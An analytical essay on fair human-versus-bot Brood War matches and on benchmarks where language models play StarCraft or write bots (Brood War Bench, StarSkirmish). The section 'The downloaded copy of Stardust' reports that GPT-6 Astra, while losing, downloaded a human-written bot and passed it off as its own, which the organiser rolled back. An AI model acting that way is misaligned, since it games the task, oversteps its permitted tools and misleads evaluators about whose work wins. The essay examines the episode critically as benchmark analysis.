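A limit on actions per minute wouldn't be enough to make a match fair. With a limit of 300 in any one minute, a bot could use 150 in a five-second battle, a rate of 1,800 a minute, and spread the rest over the other 55 seconds. The limit would have to cover short periods too, for example 25 actions in any five seconds.

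Even then, mouse accuracy and camera control would differ. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* discusses how hard it is to account for these differences in StarCraft II. DeepMind worked out AlphaStar's later camera and action limits with the professional player TLO. Organisers of a Brood War match could also work out limits with a professional, but BWAPI has no camera restriction, so someone would have to write one.

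### What a fair match would need

Song's 4–0 is weak evidence by itself, because a player facing equally strong bots would win four games in a row one time in 16. Under the same assumption, Djem5's seven wins would happen one time in 128. How the games went is more convincing than the scores, since Song needed less than half an hour for all four and Djem5 found a different weakness in each bot.

The two sides also prepared under different conditions. Developers built the bots for tournaments with thousands of games, where trying a risky opening does little harm, but a single bad choice can decide a best-of-three match. People can study a bot's published replays or practise against it at home, while the bot usually has no data on them. A player in an exhibition also has less reason to prepare carefully than one playing for a title.

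A fair match would give both sides the same information. The organisers could let the player watch about 20 of the bot's recent games and give the bot's author 20 of the player's. They should keep the bot's learning files from game to game. They should also announce about ten standard maps in advance and use each equally often, since a bot's strength can vary greatly between maps.

The number of games depends on how large a difference the match should detect. Suppose the organisers want to tell a player who wins 60 percent of games from one who wins 50 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula gives

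n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 games.

At ten minutes per game with five-minute breaks, this takes more than 48 hours of a player's time. A best-of-seven match is much more practical, but the weaker side would win it 29 percent of the time. But if the professional's true win rate is 90 percent, 12 games are usually enough. The organisers could require at least 10 wins, which such a player would reach 89 percent of the time and an evenly matched one only 2 percent.

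The formula also assumes a constant win rate, but both the player and the bot may learn during the match. One solution is to have ten players of similar strength play 20 games each, two per map, and report the early and late games separately. A bot that does well at first and then collapses has a weakness that people can find. The 200 games would be weaker evidence about the average player of that level than 200 independent games, because some of the ten might be good at playing against bots.

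Measuring how much a bot gains from its speed would take even more games. The organisers would have to compare its win rates with and without the action limit, and they would need about 390 games under each condition to detect a change from 50 to 60 percent.

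## Language models as players and as authors of bots

The people who beat the bots gave orders slowly but understood the game. Language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, are in a similar position. Their training text almost certainly includes a great deal about Brood War, but they may take many seconds to choose their next action. A model can either give orders while the game runs or write a bot in advance that plays without it. Models give the orders themselves in Ben Swerdlow's Brood War Bench, from 2026, and write bots in StarSkirmish, the benchmark that Kai McPheeters runs on OpenBW.

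Language models had already been tested in both roles in other games. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) tested them as players of the sequel. In LLM Skirmish, a contest from February 2026, models wrote code for one-on-one battles in a different strategy game and could revise it between the tournament's five rounds.

### Giving orders during the game

*Brood War Bench* describes how Swerdlow first built a version of Brood War that people could play only through AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and take many steps on its own. It is unclear whether this version runs on OpenBW or on Blizzard's program. Friends who had played only a couple of StarCraft games did surprisingly well. They said they had just told their agent to attack, and it had built a small army and carried out the whole attack. Swerdlow then wanted to know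 how well the agents would do without people.

The benchmark consists of 171 matches between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Several models played at more than one "effort" setting, which determines how much a model reasons before it acts. Each combination of model and setting played 18 games. That makes 19 combinations, and each probably met every other one once. These are eight of the top results:

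| Model and effort | Won–lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

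Astra and Sol are OpenAI models that played through Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's 18–0 record is unlikely to be luck, since a player with an 85 percent chance of winning each game would win all 18 only about one time in 20. The order of the three Astra settings is less certain, because a difference of two wins in 18 games is weak evidence.

The models played only each other, so these results measure only their relative strength. Swerdlow judged that none got beyond beginner level, and that a beginner who built photon cannons in the enemy base would have beaten every one of them. This opinion comes from watching the games rather than from measurement, but the details support it.

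### The cost of thinking

A Brood War game keeps running while a model thinks. At the Fastest game speed, 30 seconds of thought take 714 frames, enough for a headquarters to make two workers and for an attacker to cross much of the map. Astra at its highest setting acted about once every five seconds, while professionals, according to Churchill, take five to eight actions a second.

Swerdlow found that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same but were much more aware of the problem. Codex exploited its opponents' slowness by sending a single probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack their workers or buildings. One probe does little damage, but opposing models often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime.

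Swerdlow suggests that some of the lower effort settings may have done well because the models thought less. The table only weakly supports this. Sol won slightly fewer games at extra high than at low or medium, but Astra won more, and all of these differences are small. Both models took fewer actions and cost less per game at higher effort. Astra cost twice as much at low effort as at extra high, probably because each additional action required another request to the model, though longer games could also have contributed.

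The worst results seem to come from a failure to keep observing and acting, as Swerdlow describes, and not from long thinking. In one 43-minute game, xAI's Grok 4.6 at extra high effort gave only six batches of commands and never made a combat unit. It produced 11,138 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, about four a second. Current models usually write dozens a second, so Grok can't have spent most of the game reasoning. Its Codex opponent had sent six probes across the map early on, but didn't end the game any sooner even though Grok had no army.

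The models also had weaknesses that had little to do with speed. Codex often created separate subagents for the economy, for producing an army and for commanding it, and these hardly communicated. The others' plans for a larger army didn't reach the commanding subagent, which sent each new unit straight to the enemy. By Lanchester's square law, if ten units attack five defenders of equal strength together, almost nine attackers survive, but if they arrive one at a time, all ten die and nearly four defenders are left. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it timed its attacks much better and coordinated its subagents.

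The economies were small too. Five minutes into a game, Astra had 14.7 workers on average, Fable 16.7 and Grok 7.4. A headquarters producing workers continuously could have brought the total to 27 by then, given enough minerals and supply, although some of the models' workers had probably died. Grok also had 537 unspent minerals on average, enough for ten more workers.

Fable was the most ambitious player, usually expanding its economy and advancing up the technology tree instead of making only the first unit available. It won one game with mutalisks and another after building the advanced Protoss buildings that lead to high templar. In a third, Fable reached the Terran factory but still had only a small army when it was overrun by Opus 5.

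Pausing the game while a model computes its next commands, as TorchCraft does for neural networks, could separate slowness from bad judgement. A model that still sent its units in one at a time would clearly have a problem with strategy. Adding a simple scripted bot to the same matches, even one that only runs the twelve-marine attack from Churchill's lecture, would also give the results an outside reference point.

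### One hour to write a bot

A bot written by a model can give orders in every frame and costs almost nothing to run. StarSkirmish now scores each bot over 234 games, which would cost about $2,500 if the model played them itself at Astra's $10.54 per game.

Each model in StarSkirmish has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. McPheeters provides a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demo bots, the combat simulator FAP and the map library BWEM. The model can compile its bot, play practice games, and read a transcript of each game with the times of buildings, summaries of fights and a review of the economy. Whatever is in the bot's folder after an hour is the final version, so a model whose code is broken then has no working bot.

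The hour is real time, so thinking uses up some of it here as well. A model that reasons for ten minutes before each change can make at most six changes, and a model that runs on faster hardware gets more done.

The practice opponents come in five tiers. The lowest contains the demo bots, and each of the next two contains three middle-ranked bots written by humans. The fourth contains BananaBrain and Locutus. The top tier contained only Stardust until the second version added PurpleWave. All games are Protoss against Protoss on Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene or Destination. If a game reaches 60 minutes, the side with the higher score for units killed and buildings destroyed wins.

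McPheeters changed a great deal between the two versions, which appeared less than three weeks apart:

| | v0.1, 26 September 2026 | v0.2, 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Bots per model | 5 | 5 |
| Agent software | the same for every model | each company's own |
| Reasoning effort | high | the highest available |
| Human-written opponents | 9 | 10 |
| Games per pair | 6 | 18 |
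| Do the models' bots play each other? | yes | no |
| Score | scaled from Elo ratings | plain win rate |

In v0.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first, with GPT-6 Sol close behind. In v0.2, Astra led clearly and GPT-6.1 Sol came second, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. The two versions used different agent software, effort settings, opponents and scoring, so their results don't establish that Astra improved relative to Opus. Because v0.2 runs each model in its own company's software, its scores also depend on that software.

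The order of third, fourth and fifth place means very little. Gemini's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, and Opus's were 8 apart. With only five runs each, this implies margins of error of about 10 points for Gemini's average and 4 for Opus's.

### From Elo ratings to win rates

For v0.1, McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once and averaged the ratings of each model's five bots. The Elo formula then gave the share of games that a bot with this average rating, *R*, should win against the twelve reference bots (nine written by people and three demo bots). If *G(R)* is that share, the score was

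score = 100 × (G(R) − G(weakest demo bot)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest demo bot)).

Stardust therefore scored 100 and the weakest demo bot, Four Gate Dragoon, scored 0. Suppose the formula gave expected win rates in such games of 80 percent for Stardust, 5 percent for the demo bot and 35 percent for a model's bots. The model would score 100 × (35 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 40.

This score was a prediction based mostly on other games. Each model-written bot had 61 opponents, 49 of them also written by models, so about four fifths of its games were against bots like itself. If it was good at beating those bots but had a weakness that Locutus could exploit, its rating would not reflect that weakness. Elo ratings can't represent circular results like those among PurpleWave, McRave and Microwave at AIIDE 2023.

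McPheeters gives more practical reasons for the change. Elo ratings depend on who else is in the field, so a new model would have had to play everyone else's bots, and adding it could have shifted all the ratings. In v0.2, every bot plays the same 13 opponents, six times on each of the three maps. A model's score is the percentage of those games that its five bots win. McPheeters can add a new model without replaying any old games, and can compare it with earlier ones as long as the 13 opponents stay the same. Scores from v0.1 and v0.2 can't be compared because they are on different scales.

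### What a score of 38 means

A score of 38 means that the bots won 38 percent of their games, but three of the 13 opponents are demo bots whose source code every model could read. Suppose a bot beats all three every time. If it wins a share *h* of its games against the ten human-written bots, then

(3 × 100 + 10 × h) / 13 = 38, so h = 19.4 percent.

A bot that won every game against the demo bots and lost all its other games would score 23. A bot that won 80 percent of its games against the demo bots would need to win 25 percent against the human-written ones to score 38.

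Those ten bots also differ in strength. GPT-6 Astra won only 7 percent of its games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270, and no other model did better. A model that scored 38 and always beat the demo bots must therefore have won between 25 and 28 percent of its games against the other seven, Locutus and the six middle-ranked bots.

McPheeters rightly presents the 7 percent as a sign that the benchmark is far from exhausted, but it isn't a bad result for an hour's work. At AIIDE 2023, UAlbertaBot and Steamhammer, which had almost seven years of development behind it, also won less than 10 percent of their games against Stardust and against BananaBrain. Those bots had to play on ten maps and against opponents that learned over 290 games, and McPheeters considers real tournaments significantly harder. Still, the comparison suggests that Astra's bots were about as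 good against the best opponents as some established bots had been three years earlier, at least in this narrow setting.

### Practice against strong bots

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The three models with the highest scores started playing these bots early in the hour, although they lost at first. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full rarely or never played them. The exception was Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 37 although it practised almost entirely against weaker bots.

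Practice against strong opponents plausibly helps, because a model can't learn much from matches against the demo bots once its bot already beats them. But the pattern comes from only nine models and doesn't prove that the practice caused the higher scores, since a model that programs better gets a working bot sooner and has more time to test it against strong opponents. McPheeters could check this by giving the same model only the weak tiers of opponents in some runs and all the tiers in others.

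Another reason for caution is that the practice opponents are the same 13 bots that determine the score, so a model can tune its bot to their habits. CherryPi's strategy network won far fewer games against an unfamiliar version of Locutus than against the bots it had trained with. Testing against a few human-written bots that the models do not face during the hour would show how much of the score carries over to new opponents.

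McPheeters also found that the v0.1 scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. The v0.2 scores still matched two less prominent programming tests well, but their correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited general ranking, was only 0.26. McPheeters suggests that developers may be tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks. Nine models are too few to conclude much, since a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.8 could have produced 0.26.

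### The downloaded copy of Stardust

Between the two versions, McPheeters streamed a separate contest in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus played each other and human-made bots, including tscmoo's neural-network bot Pluto. On 2 October 2026, Astra, which had been losing, downloaded a copy of Stardust and used it as its own bot.

McPheeters noticed and posted that he was rolling back Astra's code "so its not contaminated and allowing it to continue". A few hours later he said Astra could now beat top-tier bots, Kotzer (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat Instead*, a report for the games site Kotaku. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) gives the same order of events. By Monday only Pluto remained to be beaten, according to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026).

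Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that on Sunday McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid losing all 1,000 games, and answered two hours later that it could not. The quoted posts don't name the opponent, but it was probably Pluto. A bot with a 0.3 percent chance of winning each game would have won at least one of 1,000 about 95 percent of the time.

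The organiser reported the download and the rollback, so both are well established. The claim that Astra "got frustrated" is not well established. It comes from a post by Rod Breslau, who was following the contest, and later appeared in headlines. The download followed losses, but that doesn't show what went on inside the model. Kotzer's article also says that Astra lied, but it describes no false statement by the model and no attempt to hide what it had done.

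Whether this was cheating depends partly on Astra's instructions, which the press reports don't quote. If McPheeters told it to write its own bot, it broke a rule. If he only asked for a bot that wins, it found a solution that nobody had thought to exclude. Either way, it probably violated Stardust's licence, since Nielsen, who publishes the code as bmnielsen, doesn't allow forks in competitions without permission. People had already passed off Nielsen's work as their own in 2018, when they entered near-copies of his bot Locutus.

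McPheeters restored the code, but the rollback may not have removed all of Stardust's influence. If Astra had read Stardust's source files and continued in the same conversation, it could still have used what it read, and its later wins against top-tier bots would then be partly due to Stardust. If it ran the bot without reading the code, it would have had little to reuse.

This episode didn't affect the scores in v0.2, which turns off the agents' web search and page-fetching tools and gives them no other internet access.

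### What the models may already have read

A model without internet access can still draw on its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. By then, the code of UAlbertaBot, Steamhammer, Locutus and Stardust had been public for years, as had the code of many other bots that AIIDE's organisers published. Astra may well have been trained on all of it, including the code of the opponents it had to beat.

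Astra evidently didn't reproduce Stardust from its training data. A faithful copy would win about half its games against the original. Even if it lost every game to PurpleWave and BananaBrain, it would win about 17 percent of its games against the three bots combined, while Astra's bots won only 7 percent. Smaller borrowings are much harder to rule out. The training data might have provided a good opening, a rule for when dragoons should retreat, or an example of a situation that Stardust handles badly.

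Where a model's ideas come from doesn't matter if the question is whether it can produce a decent bot in an hour. Human authors read each other's code too, and Gant learned a lot that way before writing PurpleWave. But the score can't show that a model worked out good Brood War tactics from its practice games, which is closer to what McPheeters says the benchmark tests.

Researchers could investigate this by comparing the models' code with the public bots, much as tournament organisers look for forks, or by adding unpublished opponents written after the models' training ended. They could also change the game's rules, because OpenBW's engine can be modified. If a researcher altered the range of dragoons or the cost of a gateway, remembered openings and thresholds would become less useful, while a model that learned from practice could adapt. The human-written bots also rely on the normal values,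 so the models' bots would have to play each other or new demo bots adjusted to the altered rules.

### One matchup, three maps, one hour

StarSkirmish covers a small part of what a tournament bot has to do. A Protoss bot at AIIDE also meets Terran and Zerg opponents, whose early attacks and cloaked units require different defences. All three StarSkirmish maps have two starting positions, so the bot always knows where its enemy starts. With only three maps, one map can have a large effect on the results. Destination, for example, strongly favoured BananaBrain over Stardust at AIIDE 2023.

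The one-hour limit probably limits how well the models do. When v0.1 appeared, McPheeters wrote that the best models now benefit significantly from working longer, and announced versions with much more time. No version seems to have appeared since v0.2. Astra's reported wins against top-tier bots in the October contest also suggest that more time helps, since it could keep improving its bot over many hours. But nobody seems to have published the number of games or the win rates, and the possible influence of Stardust's code makes the result hard to interpret.

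Future scores may also become harder to interpret. McPheeters has partnered with Good Start Labs to offer StarSkirmish as a reinforcement learning environment, where developers could train their models on this task. A model trained by writing thousands of Protoss bots for the same three maps would probably score much higher, but it might not be any better at programming for a game it hadn't seen.
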